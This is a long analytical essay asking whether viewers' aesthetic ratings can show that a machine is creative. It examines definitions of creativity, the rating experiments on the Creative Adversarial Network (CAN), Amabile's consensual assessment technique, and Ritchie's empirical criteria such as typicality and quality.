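# Do aesthetic ratings show that a machine is creative?

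## The question and the definitions of creativity

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether a computer program can be creative. The question has become more pressing now that programs make pictures, poems and music that many people like as much as human work. Some researchers ask people to rate machine-made and human-made pieces, often without telling them which is which, and credit the machine with some creativity, or even some intelligence, when its pieces do well. In *CAN*, a paper on a program that makes mostly abstract paintings, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) wrote that the ability to produce creative work at a human level is "fundamental to show that Artificial Intelligence algorithms are in fact intelligent".

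Ordinary usage has shifted in the same direction. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, tracked how often "creative AI" and phrases like "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appear in Google's corpus of printed books, and found that "creative AI" rose steeply from about 2017. They concede that the count includes sentences that reject the idea of creative AI. People therefore discuss the idea more than they did, but it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that more of them accept it.

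Computational creativity is the research field that builds and studies such programs. Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, treat it as a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems whose behaviour unbiased observers would deem creative. Researchers have set their programs tasks that people call creative when a human does them, and Ritchie (2007) lists painting, music, mathematical concepts, stories, jokes and poems. Two painting programs are discussed constantly. Harold Cohen, an established painter, conceived AARON in the late 1960s at the University of California San Diego and, according to the Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen*, kept developing it until he died in 2016. AARON drew and later coloured its own pictures, and major galleries showed them. In one project, Simon Colton's program The Painting Fool extracted key phrases from a Guardian newspaper article,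 searched the web for images using each phrase, and assembled the results into a collage. For an article about the war in Afghanistan, the collage included a bomber, an explosion, a mother with a baby and a field of war graves. The field's yearly conference met for the seventeenth time in 2026, in Coimbra. According to the Association for Computational Creativity (2026), the programme had 27 full papers, 38 short ones and a celebration of Margaret Boden, the cognitive scientist whose definition of creativity has probably been the most influential in the field.

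### The inference, step by step

People who argue from ratings to creativity seldom write out every step. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. People rate the machine's work highly, so the work is valuable.
2. The work is also new.
3. Whatever makes new and valuable things is creative.
4. Creativity is a form of intelligence.
5. So the machine is creative and, to that extent, intelligent.

The conclusion (5) follows from the four premises. Anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or show that a word changes its meaning within the argument.

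There is some reason to infer value from ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) bases the case for the value of machine-made art on galleries that show the pictures, record labels that release the music, and viewers who enjoy the works before they learn where the works came from. A human painter's reputation rests on much the same evidence. But Elgammal and colleagues grant, following Colton, that judging whether a thing is beautiful differs from judging whether it is creative. A score for liking, by itself, supports only premise 1.

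Premise 4 has respectable support. The psychology textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* (UCF Pressbooks) describes creativity as "a vital form of intelligence". Colton and Wiggins make the more careful claim that creative behaviour in people draws on a full set of intelligent abilities. This doesn't show that the same is true of machines. A strong human chess player draws on memory, patience and nerve, but it doesn't follow that a chess program has nerve.

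### New, valuable and perhaps surprising

Premise 3 is close to what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, under which something is creative if it is both original and effective. Most people now cite a 2012 article by Runco and Jaeger for it, although versions go back to the 1950s. "Original" means at least new. In place of "effective", some researchers use "useful", "valuable", "fitting" or "appropriate to the task", and the choice can matter quite a lot when the object is a painting. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, describes some pairing of novelty with usefulness as by far the most common definition in the research literature.

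Why both? A meaningless string of letters can be new, and hardly anyone would call it creative. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, give a pair of examples that pull in opposite directions: an airplane made of cinder blocks, which is original and useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful and unoriginal. They then ask how an assessor should combine the two qualities into one number. Let O be originality and U usefulness, each between 0 and 1. If the assessor adds them, the cinder-block airplane (O = 1, U = 0) scores 1, exactly as much as a decent idea with 0.5 on each. Multiplying fixes that, since the airplane and the wheel both drop to zero, but it also pushes the decent idea down to 0.25, which seems harsh for something middling on both counts. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean,

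C = Uᵅ × Oᵝ, with α + β = 1.

With equal weights this is √(U × O). The decent idea gets 0.5, and the airplane and the wheel still get nothing.

The weights allow for differences in what fields and cultures value, and they can change a score a lot. A picture with an originality of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.4 scores about 0.71 if originality carries 70 percent of the weight, and about 0.51 if usefulness does. Someone other than the people who rated the picture chooses the weights.

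Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, instead defines creativity as an ability of the maker, the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas. "Ideas" includes sculptures, houses and jet engines as well as theories, and "valuable" may mean interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex. In her book *The Creative Mind*, she also requires that the ideas be surprising. Simonton requires surprise too, borrowing from patent law the rule that an invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. Elgammal and colleagues distinguish surprise from novelty using definitions from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Novelty is how far a thing differs from what an observer has met before, and surprisingness is how far it disagrees with what the observer expected. After ten abstract canvases in a row, a plain portrait of a man in a hat may surprise a visitor even if nothing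 in it is new.

Boden distinguishes two kinds of creativity. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody else has ever had it before. Newton's calculus was P-creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton did not know that. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, so Boden thinks P-creativity is the thing to explain. By her account, programs have produced both kinds. The BACON programs recovered Boyle's law and Ohm's law from the kind of data that human scientists had used centuries earlier, so their results were only P-creative. Her H-creative example is a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent.

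For a program that makes pictures, P-novelty comes cheap. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counts a program's outputs as new if they differ from its own past outputs, and a generator of random letters can meet that standard all day long. Boden makes a similar point about combining stored ideas, which a computer can do "until kingdom come"; the hard part is getting it to produce combinations of which most, or even many, are worth having. So premise 2 does rather little in the argument from ratings. Nearly all the weight falls on premise 1, and therefore on what the raters like. (If the raters also call the picture new, they are reporting that it is new to them, and that is a different standard from either of Boden's.)

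### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as puns do. A joke-writing program called JAPE produced some puns, including "bizarre bazaar" for a strange market. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the rules of an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space, already allowed. A cook does this by making a dish that is new to the family but keeps to the habits of a national cuisine. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Two children do this on a small scale when they decide that a tic-tac-toe player may slide a piece already on the board. Schoenberg did it on a large scale when he dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in its home key.

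The line between exploring and transforming is blurry, as Boden admits. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules ruled out, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial. Geraint Wiggins, who later formalized her scheme, treats transformation as exploration one level up. Boden's three kinds of creativity do not please audiences equally. Transformational work breaks rules that the audience values, and her own example is van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. If she is right, contemporaries' ratings are least reliable for the most radical sort of creativity, and a picture that hundreds of strangers like on sight probably fits fairly well within a style they already know. Ratings are still relevant because value is part of her definition. Boden holds that science alone cannot identify creative ideas and that identifying them requires the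 judgments of a society, of which raters are a small and rather odd sample.

### Work, process and maker

These definitions all use the adjective "creative", which people apply to designs, to processes, and to people such as Beyoncé. Mel Rhodes collected 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination and sorted what he found under four headings: the person, the process, the product, and the "press", meaning the surroundings that influence a maker and receive the work. Jordanous (2014), in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, applies these headings to machines. Most psychological definitions apply the word first to the product, and call a process or a person creative because of the product. Jordanous cites Kagan, who wrote in an older book on creativity that creativity belongs to the product and that, if a man made it, "we give him the honor of the adjective".

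Moving the word "creative" from a picture to its maker does little harm when the maker is a person. A painting usually has one obvious maker, and everybody already assumes that the maker has a mind, a taste and some reason for painting. Those assumptions are in dispute when the maker is a program. Someone who says "what a creative picture" is talking about the picture. Premises 1 and 2 are also about the picture, but premise 3 is about a maker and premise 4 is about a mental capacity. The argument therefore uses praise for a picture to reach a conclusion about a machine.

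It isn't clear who or what should be called creative. The candidates are the programmer, the program, perhaps a user who typed a request, and often the many painters whose work the program learned from. Boden reports that many people credit only the programmer. Against them she cites Cohen, who called himself a first-class colourist and his program AARON a world-class one, and who admitted that he would not have had the courage to use some of AARON's colour schemes. This is decent evidence that Cohen wasn't the source of everything good in the pictures, but it does not show that the rest came from anything like a mind, and Boden doesn't say that it did. She thinks whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer at present.

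Kim and Runco's formula shows how much the choice of definition can affect a creativity score. It allows an assessor to add further factors, including intentionality, which they set at zero for anything an AI made alone. Suppose a person and an AI working alone make identical pictures, each rated 0.8 for originality and 0.8 for usefulness. With only those two factors, both pictures score 0.8. If intentionality is added with equal weight, and the person's work was fully intentional, her picture scores about 0.86 and the AI's scores 0, although the pictures and their ratings are unchanged. Kim and Runco present the formula as a measure of products and warn against confusing products with the processes behind them, yet adding intentionality makes the score depend on a fact about the maker. An assessor may have good reasons to include it, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than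 the ratings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes whether a computer could behave as if it were creative from whether it could really be creative. It answers yes to the first question, since producing new and valuable works is enough. The answer to the second depends on what else, if anything, creativity requires, and the literature contains four main views on this. On the product view, which Ritchie defended in its plainest form, an assessor should judge creativity from the finished work alone, because that is how people normally judge one another. On the process view, which Colton holds, how the maker produced the work must count too. The agency condition, whose foremost defender is the philosopher Berys Gaut, restricts creativity to makers that act on their own intentions, usually conscious ones. Pearson and colleagues reject that condition and hold that creativity is a stable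 ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not by chance, which a machine could have without intending anything.

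## What viewers said about pictures from the Creative Adversarial Network

In June 2017 three computer scientists and an art historian, led by Ahmed Elgammal of Rutgers University, published a picture-making program called the Creative Adversarial Network, or CAN. They mixed its pictures with paintings by human artists and showed them to paid viewers online. The viewers often took the program's pictures for human work, and they scored them above works from one of the world's leading art fairs. Elgammal and colleagues had designed the program to make new pictures (premise 2 of the argument from ratings), and they used the ratings to find out whether the pictures were good (premise 1). Few experiments set out both premises so plainly.

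### New, but not too new

The network's design is based on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory of why people like art. Berlyne held that art pleases people partly by raising their arousal, meaning how alert or excited they are on a scale from sleep to fury. He called a thing's power to raise arousal its arousal potential. He thought art's arousal potential comes mainly from novelty, surprisingness, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlingness (having several meanings that may not fit together).

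On a graph of pleasure against arousal potential, the curve starts near zero, where things are boring. It peaks at a moderate level of arousal potential, then drops below zero, where things are unpleasant. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, drew a curve of this kind in 1874 for the strength of feeling that stimuli of different intensity produce. According to *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2024), Berlyne named it the Wundt curve in 1970.

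Another psychologist, Colin Martindale, applied the curve to the history of art in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). People get used to what they see repeatedly, so a style that excited its first audience bores a later one. Artists therefore have to keep raising the arousal potential of their work. If they raise it too far, viewers like the work less, so they make the smallest change that will offset the boredom. Martindale called this the principle of least effort. When a style has no room left for small changes, artists break with it and start another. Simonton's outline of the theory, *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse* (2015), likens it to Darwin's, with the pleasure that works give playing the role of selection. Elgammal and colleagues chose Martindale's theory among theories of artistic progress because they found it "computationally feasible".

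The evidence for the hump is mixed. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, used a newer kind of image generator to make less and less typical pictures of aliens and asked people to score the pictures' creativity from 0 to 5. The scores climbed to about 4, then fell to 0 as the pictures became too strange. This matches the predicted shape, but it comes from pictures of one subject and five training runs. Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016), in *Berlyne Revisited*, looked for the same shape in people's responses to complexity and mostly did not find it. They had 206 women rate photographs, cartoons and paintings. After allowing for familiarity, they found that more complex paintings were rated slightly more beautiful, slightly less pleasant and neither more nor less likeable. In a second experiment, with music, the hump appeared only for beauty. The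 curve may therefore depend on which word the questionnaire uses.

There is also reason to doubt that viewers like ambiguity, the property CAN relies on most. According to *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty*, which covers three studies, viewers like art less when they are more uncertain about it, and the pleasure comes from resolving the uncertainty by finding a meaning. CAN's training makes a picture hard to assign to a style but does nothing to give the viewer a meaning to find.

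### "Is this art?" and "which style is this?"

CAN is a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator turns a list of random numbers (100 in CAN) into a picture. The discriminator receives both real paintings and the generator's pictures, and computes the probability that each is a real painting. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate the two more accurately and adjusting the generator so that its pictures get higher probabilities. The generator never receives a painting, only the discriminator's output for the pictures it has just produced.

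If training goes well, the generator makes pictures much like those in the collection. Elgammal and colleagues call this emulation and say it is not creative, because nothing pushes the generator towards anything new. A generator that somehow had access to the collection and returned a Monet from it would meet its training goal perfectly.

CAN's discriminator also learns to classify paintings by style. It trained on 75,753 paintings from WikiArt, an online collection, each with one of 25 style labels such as Early Renaissance, Rococo or Pop Art. The styles are very unevenly represented, with 13,060 Impressionist paintings and 98 action paintings. For every generated picture, the discriminator sends back an art probability, which is the probability that the picture comes from the collection, and 25 style probabilities, one per style. Training pushes the generator both to raise the art probability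 and to make the style probabilities as even as possible.

The second pressure comes from a term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σₖ [ (1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ) ]

Here K is the number of styles, and pₖ is the probability the discriminator gives to style k. Each style's term in L is smallest when pₖ equals 1/K. With 25 styles, L is therefore lowest when the discriminator gives every style 4 percent and so cannot tell which one the picture belongs to. If the only styles were Baroque and Cubism, a 50–50 split would give an L of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), a 90–10 split 2.41, and a 99–1 split 4.62. As one style's probability approaches 1, L grows without limit. Elgammal and colleagues preferred this formula to plain entropy, a more familiar measure of evenness, because of its steep penalty.

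The two signals conflict because the easiest way for a picture to look like art is to look like a known style, which L penalizes. The result should be a picture close to existing art that fits none of the labels, which is a mathematical version of Martindale's small departure. *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (Baker, 2024) later applied the idea to diffusion models, the newer kind of generator that Song and Elgammal used. But L measures only confusion among 25 labels. It doesn't compare a picture with individual paintings, and an even blend of familiar styles would satisfy it.

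CAN's pictures contain no recognizable figures, and Elgammal and colleagues asked whether the network was simply failing to imitate art. They trained three other networks on the same paintings. Two were plain GANs, one low-resolution and one high-resolution, and they produced no recognizable figures either. The third was CAN without the term L. It still learned to classify paintings by style, and it produced hazy portraits, landscapes, buildings and religious scenes. So the same design could approximate figures, and L steered it away from them. This is decent evidence that the abstraction isn't just a failure to imitate, but much weaker evidence of novelty, since abstract painting was about a century old by 2017.

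Elgammal later suggested in The Conversation's *Meet AICAN, a machine that operates as an autonomous artist* that the program probably builds on recent trends such as abstraction because it has to make something new. But the 2017 loss contains no dates. It seems likelier that faces, drapery and trees help a classifier identify a style, and that pictures without them are harder to classify.

### The four experiments

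Elgammal and colleagues wanted to compare CAN with human art that counted as creative at the time, reasoning that a comparison with Impressionists would only test how well it imitates. They used 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings from 1945 to 2007, many by famous artists, and 25 works from Art Basel 2016, a fair they placed at "the frontiers of human creativity". They picked the Art Basel works at random after excluding any with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which might have given away a human maker. The study included 125 CAN pictures and showed all images at 512 by 512 pixels.

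In the first experiment, 18 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, looked at one picture at a time. They said whether an artist or a computer had made it, then rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5. Each picture got ten responses, so each worker judged roughly 150 pictures on average. The workers said an artist had made 53 percent of CAN's pictures, 41 percent of the Art Basel works, 85 percent of the Abstract Expressionist works and 35 percent of the low-resolution GAN's pictures.

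The second experiment used the same human works and CAN pictures but replaced the other GAN with the high-resolution one. Each picture again got ten responses, though Elgammal and colleagues do not say how many people gave them. This time the raters first scored each picture for liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity, then judged who had made it. They said an artist had made 75 percent of CAN's pictures, 48 percent of the Art Basel works and 85 percent of the Abstract Expressionist ones.

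In a third experiment, 21 people rated the pictures without being asked who made them, again with ten responses per picture. They looked at each picture for at least five seconds, then rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5. One was that they began to see the artist's intentionality and that the picture looked deliberately composed. The others were about visual structure, a sense that the picture was communicating with them, and inspiration. On intentionality, CAN averaged 3.3, the Abstract Expressionists 2.8 and Art Basel 2.5. Elgammal and colleagues had predicted that the human artists would score higher, and reported being surprised that CAN scored highest on all four statements.

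| Pictures | By an artist (asked first) | By an artist (asked last) | Liking (second experiment) | Novelty | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.3 |
| Plain GAN (low, then high resolution) | 35% | 65% | 3.23 | 3.08 | not tested |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.8 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.5 |

The fourth experiment used no human paintings. Art history students saw pairs of pictures side by side, one from CAN and one from the version without L, and said which was more novel and which was more appealing. They picked CAN's as more novel 59.47 percent of the time and as more appealing 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Elgammal and colleagues give neither the number of students nor a significance test. Still, this is the cleanest of the four designs because the two networks differ only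 in L. The result supports the claim that L makes a difference viewers notice. But the students may have preferred CAN's pictures because flaws can be harder to see in an abstract picture than in a portrait.

### How much weight the numbers can carry

Samples of 18 and 21 people are small for drawing conclusions about how people in general see art. Elgammal and colleagues published significance tests only for CAN against the plain GANs, not for CAN against the human works. I made a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations, assuming that the deviations describe the spread from picture to picture. The 12-point gap between CAN and Art Basel in the first experiment is about two standard errors, which is borderline. In the second experiment, the gap is more than five standard errors. The chance selection of pictures therefore cannot easily explain the second result, but the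 calculation does not correct for a skewed set of human works or an unusual group of raters.

The Art Basel set looks skewed. Twelve of its 25 works came from only five artists, and six dated from before 1990, including two from 1956 by David Smith, so "contemporary" is a loose label. A bigger problem is that Elgammal and colleagues left works with obvious brush strokes out of this set but describe no such filter for the Abstract Expressionist set, which they chose for its lack of figures. Visible brush strokes are one of the better clues that a person made a picture. The difference may account for some of the gap between the Abstract Expressionists' 85 percent and Art Basel's 41 percent, and the filter made it easier for CAN to match the fair. Excluding such clues is reasonable in a test of composition and colour alone, but it weakens the support for the paper's headline claim that viewers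 "could not distinguish" CAN's pictures from work at top art fairs.

Raters recognized Abstract Expressionist paintings as human work far more often than they attributed CAN's pictures to people. Retellings blurred the difference between the Abstract Expressionists and other human artists. The College of Charleston, where the art historian Marian Mazzone teaches, described CAN's pictures as "indistinguishable from art made by humans". Hyperallergic's *Humans Prefer Computer-Generated Paintings to Those at Art Basel* has an accurate headline, but the article reports that participants largely preferred the machine's works to human ones. In both experiments that measured liking, participants liked the Abstract Expressionist paintings slightly more than CAN's.

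The share of answers attributing the same CAN pictures to an artist rose from 53 to 75 percent when the question about the maker came last. Elgammal and colleagues had expected a rise because they thought people would guess at random when asked first and think harder after looking closely. That may be right, but answering five questions about novelty, ambiguity and the like could also lead raters to treat the picture as a work of art, and so to answer "artist". The Abstract Expressionists stayed at 85 percent in both experiments, which is consistent with either explanation if people already recognized the style. Under either explanation, a figure that changes by 22 points with the order of the questions is a poor measure of anything fixed in the pictures.

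The real contemporary art, from Art Basel, came last on every question in the second experiment, including novelty, even though the experimenters had picked it as an example of what is new. The high-resolution GAN, which they regard as merely emulative, beat it on novelty, liking and apparent human authorship. If the scores measure creativity, then a network built only to imitate is more creative than the artists at a leading fair. Some critics of contemporary art may accept that, but others have reason to think that the raters were responding to something else, such as how much was going on in the picture. Art Basel also had the lowest complexity score, 2.46 against CAN's 3.34.

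The intentionality scores need similar care. Elgammal and colleagues took the statements from a study by Snapper, Oranç and colleagues (2015). That study, *Your kid could not have done that*, found that people without art training could tell Abstract Expressionist paintings from similar-looking ones by children and animals at better than chance, and that they did so by how intentional and structured the paintings looked. Looking intentional was a fair guide to a trained artist's hand in that setting, but not in the CAN study, where the program's pictures scored higher than the artists'. The statement also refers to "the artist's intentionality" and "this painting", so anyone who answered it had to imagine an artist first. CAN averaged 2.7 for communication and 2.5 for inspiration, both below the neutral midpoint of 3. The typical rater leaned towards disagreeing that its pictures communicated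 or inspired, and disagreed more strongly that the human-made ones did.

### What Elgammal and colleagues concluded

Elgammal and colleagues raise some of these doubts in their 2017 paper. They write that CAN's lead over the plain GAN on the artist-or-computer question does not mean it is more creative, because a system that copied human art perfectly, without innovating, would score higher still. They rule out copying by CAN because its pictures look unlike the paintings it learned from, an argument based on inspecting the pictures and the training rather than on the scores.

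They also don't settle why viewers preferred CAN's pictures to those from Art Basel. They suggest that people may prefer older styles, in which case a high score might even be a sign that a picture is less creative. *Imaginative Walks* (Jha, Yi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that CAN co-author Mohamed Elhoseiny worked on, gives this some support. In that study, 341 people rated pictures from several newer networks. When one of the networks was trained with an improved version of CAN's loss, the pictures farthest from the training paintings averaged 3.01 for liking, and the closest ones averaged 3.61. Jha and colleagues interpret their results as a Wundt curve, in which people like moderate departures most. But a simple preference for the familiar would also explain why the closest pictures scored higher than the farthest ones.

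The 2017 paper's main claim about creativity is that CAN meets three criteria that Colton had proposed for a creative system: producing novel things (imagination), producing good things (skill) and assessing its own work. The viewers' ratings are the evidence for skill. For imagination and self-assessment, Elgammal and colleagues point to the two signals, which push the generator away from known styles and check each picture as it is produced. So even on their own account, the ratings establish only one of the three criteria, and the other two depend on the algorithm's design. They also grant that the system has no semantic understanding of art or its subject matter. In *Darwinian Creativity as a Model for Computational Creativity*, the philosopher Alice Helliwell argues, without relying on ratings, that CAN fits a Darwinian account of creativity because its process contains blind variation.

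Elgammal still judges programs by how they work. Song and Elgammal accept that current image generators make diverse, high-quality pictures, but argue that these systems "fundamentally lack creativity" because their training rewards typical outputs.

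## The view that creativity should be judged by the work alone

Elgammal and colleagues used ratings as evidence of CAN's skill and relied on its algorithm for the rest of their case. On the product view, they didn't need the algorithm, because an assessor can judge creativity by whether the finished pictures are new and good. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) defines creativity in this way for paintings and chess games, and reports that researchers give the product more attention than the person or the process.

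### Amabile's panels of judges

Psychologists who define creativity as originality plus effectiveness have never agreed on a rule for deciding how original and how effective a given poem is. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a method that needs no such rule, the consensual assessment technique. A researcher gives a set of works, say thirty collages, to several people who know the field. Each judge rates the collages only for creativity, without conferring and without a checklist of what creativity consists of. If the judges' scores agree closely, the researcher uses each collage's average score as the measure of its creativity. The procedure matches Amabile's definition, which says that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

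The consensual assessment technique depends on agreement among judges. If two judges rank four collages in the same order and a third ranks them in reverse, the average ranks will bunch together in the middle, and the researcher will learn little except that the judges had different things in mind. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe the method as accepting that judgments of creativity are subjective and staying neutral about the criteria. Baer and McKool (2014) call it the gold standard in the title of their paper, *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*. They hold that the more widely used tests, which measure divergent thinking (roughly, how many different ideas a person can come up with), have little validity.

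*Human Creativity and AI* (2025) credits Amabile with the practical argument that people can assess a product more easily and more objectively than a personality or a process. Another argument is that judging the work alone is fairer, since a judge who knows nothing about the maker can't mark a work down because the maker is old, unknown or a machine. Orchestras audition players behind a screen for much the same reason. Magni, Park and Chao (2023), in *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers*, follow Amabile in treating creativity as a property of the artifact, whoever made it. They therefore counted it as bias when some of their participants gave lower scores to work labelled as AI-made.

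Amabile applied the view to machines in 2020, writing that "judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from" (quoted by Pearson and colleagues). If the judges find a product novel for its domain and appropriate to some task, she wrote, we have to accept their verdict. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) goes further and argues that any entity able to generate novel and useful ideas would be creative, which is premise 3 of the argument from ratings. *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?* (2024) gives a statistical version, in which a model is as creative as a hypothetical person if an evaluator can't tell their works apart.

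Amabile's method requires more than a survey of what people like, though. The raters in the CAN study were online workers who were not chosen for their knowledge of painting, and they were never asked how creative a picture was. By the standards of Amabile's method, which is the best the product view has, their ratings are rather weak evidence of creativity. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews the literature on how much a judge has to know.

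Even expert judges can agree for the wrong reasons. Close agreement means that they are responding to the same thing, but that could be technical polish or the fashion of the decade rather than creativity. Van Gogh's contemporaries, for example, mostly agreed that his paintings had little value, though they are now widely admired.

Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, used ChatGPT to score people's work on constrained creative tasks and found it about as consistent as expert judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results for short stories. Automatic text measures had almost no correlation with any of the 11 qualities that human judges scored, and language models acting as judges showed a marked preference for their own kind of writing. The two findings are compatible,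 since a judge can be consistent and still disagree with human readers. For now, the product view still depends on people to decide what is good.

### Ritchie's reasons for ignoring a program's workings

Amabile's method measures the creativity of works. Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist who helped to build the joke program JAPE, asked how to tell whether a program had behaved creatively on a particular occasion. In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), he argued that an assessor may look at what the program produced and at the existing works that shaped the program, but not at the steps it took. He correctly suspected that this would be his most contentious assumption.

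Ritchie (2001), in *Assessing Creativity*, thinks that the same evidence of creativity should be enough for people and machines. He points out that if a woman paints a good picture that is radically different from anything she has painted or seen, others will usually call her creative, and they seldom ask what went on in her head. He accuses Boden of setting a higher bar for machines. Boden looks for a transformed conceptual space in both people and programs. With a person, she has to infer the transformation from the artwork, but with a program she also wants to find it in the workings.

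But people do ask who made a work, and how, when they have reason to be suspicious, as teachers do when an essay is far too good. Ritchie calls the question of whether somebody worked unaided relatively minor. It is minor for most painters because the answer is nearly always yes. Experimental evidence also suggests that viewers care about more than the product. *From Product to Producer* (Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated a robot's creativity higher as they saw more of its process and of the robot itself. Ritchie could reply that these viewers were distracted, but he would then be saying how people ought to judge, and his argument rests on how they do judge.

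A related reason is that assessors can't observe a poet's thoughts, so they judge poets by their poems, other existing poems, and perhaps facts such as how long the writing took. Ritchie wants a definition for computers to use only comparable facts. He acknowledges that programs are easier to inspect than poets, but argues that if assessors judge people without knowing their inner workings, they shouldn't demand to know a machine's. This argument therefore depends on his claim about how people judge each other.

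Ritchie's argument about circularity does not depend on his others, and it is probably his best. Suppose a researcher believes that programs become creative by reasoning about their own rules, and writes that into the definition of creativity. In any later experiment, the programs that reason about their own rules will then count as the creative ones, even if their poems are dreadful. This is like testing a medicine and counting patients as cured only if they took it. Ritchie wants to leave open which mechanisms lead to creativity, so he keeps mechanisms out of the definition.

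Ritchie used a similar argument against Colton, who had suggested to him that a program that gets good results simply is more creative than one that gets the same results laboriously. Ritchie asked whether simplicity was only a tie-breaker and, if not, how an assessor should weigh it against the quality of the output when the two conflict.

The circularity argument works only against definitions of creativity that require a mechanism the definer already favours. An assessor could rule out results that are pure luck without specifying a mechanism or prejudging which programs will do well.

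Ritchie does allow assessors to consider process in one way. If an artist devises a highly original way of making a sculpture and hires technicians to carry it out, he says, an assessor can treat the method as an abstract artefact and judge its creativity against other methods. By the same rule, a panel could admire CAN's loss function more than its pictures, and Elgammal and colleagues would get the credit for the loss function.

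### Typicality, quality and the inspiring set

Ritchie put the view in numerical terms. He begins with the basic items, meaning everything a program could output given its type of data. For a poetry program, these are all the possible strings of words, most of which are rubbish. Human judges give each item the program actually produces two scores between 0 and 1. Typicality, typ(x), is how far the item counts as an example of its kind, and quality, val(x), is how good an example it is. JAPE's testers had asked schoolchildren very similar questions: whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, report that on average the children took the items for jokes and found them fairly funny, though less funny than those in children's joke books.

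Typicality was worth measuring in the programs of 2007 because it was often doubtful that they had written a poem, whereas critics of human poets can take this for granted. Ritchie also uses typicality in his account of novelty, which has two parts. One is departure from the norms of the genre, shown by a low typicality score, and the other is distance from the inspiring set, the existing works that shaped the program. He doesn't ask judges how original an item is because their answers would draw on everything they had ever seen, and he is interested in what is new for the program, which Boden calls P-creativity.

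A jumble of words and a revolutionary poem can both get a low typicality score, but the quality score distinguishes them. Early Cubist paintings, for example, were very good but atypical of paintings at the time. Ritchie (2001) suggests that, in his scheme, transformational creativity might consist of a program producing many items that score high on quality and low on typicality, but would score high on typicality under some later standard.

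Call the set of outputs R and the inspiring set I. Ritchie listed 14 criteria in 2001 and 18 in 2007, nearly all of them averages or ratios. Three of the ratios cover most of what matters here:

- share of good outputs = |{x in R : val(x) ≥ γ}| / |R|
- share of good but untypical outputs = |{x in R : val(x) ≥ γ and typ(x) ≤ β}| / |R|
- share of outputs that are not copies = 1 − |I ∩ R| / |R|

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The assessor chooses γ, the score at which an item counts as good, and β, the score below which it counts as untypical.

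Suppose that five known pictures shaped a program, and that it outputs ten pictures, two of which are exact copies of pictures from the original five. The judges rate six of the ten as high in quality, and two of those six as untypical. The share of outputs that are good is 6/10 = 0.6, the share that are good but untypical is 2/10 = 0.2, and the share that are not copies is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. In Ritchie's original version of the criteria, the assessor also sets a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, this program passes on quality and on not copying, but fails on good but untypical work.

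The figures need to be read together, because if both copies are among the six good pictures, the program gets credit for two pictures that somebody else made. Colton, Pease and Ritchie call the good outputs that lie outside the inspiring set the "creative set", which in this case would contain four pictures. The share of non-copies is also easy to inflate. Changing one pixel in each copy raises it from 0.8 to 1, because the formula detects only exact matches. Ritchie regards this as an important weakness and suggests counting anything within some chosen distance of the inspiring set as a copy.

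The scheme has been used on real programs. Ritchie describes how Pablo Gervás applied it to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse. The inspiring set was a single sixteenth-century sonnet, and volunteers scored 168 stanzas for syntax and aesthetic qualities. Gervás tried five settings. Three, shown here beside the invented program, use the same value for γ and β, and the other two pair a high value with a low one.

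| Share of outputs | Invented program | WASP, cut-offs at 0.7 | WASP, cut-offs at 0.5 | WASP, cut-offs at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Good but untypical | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Not copies | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

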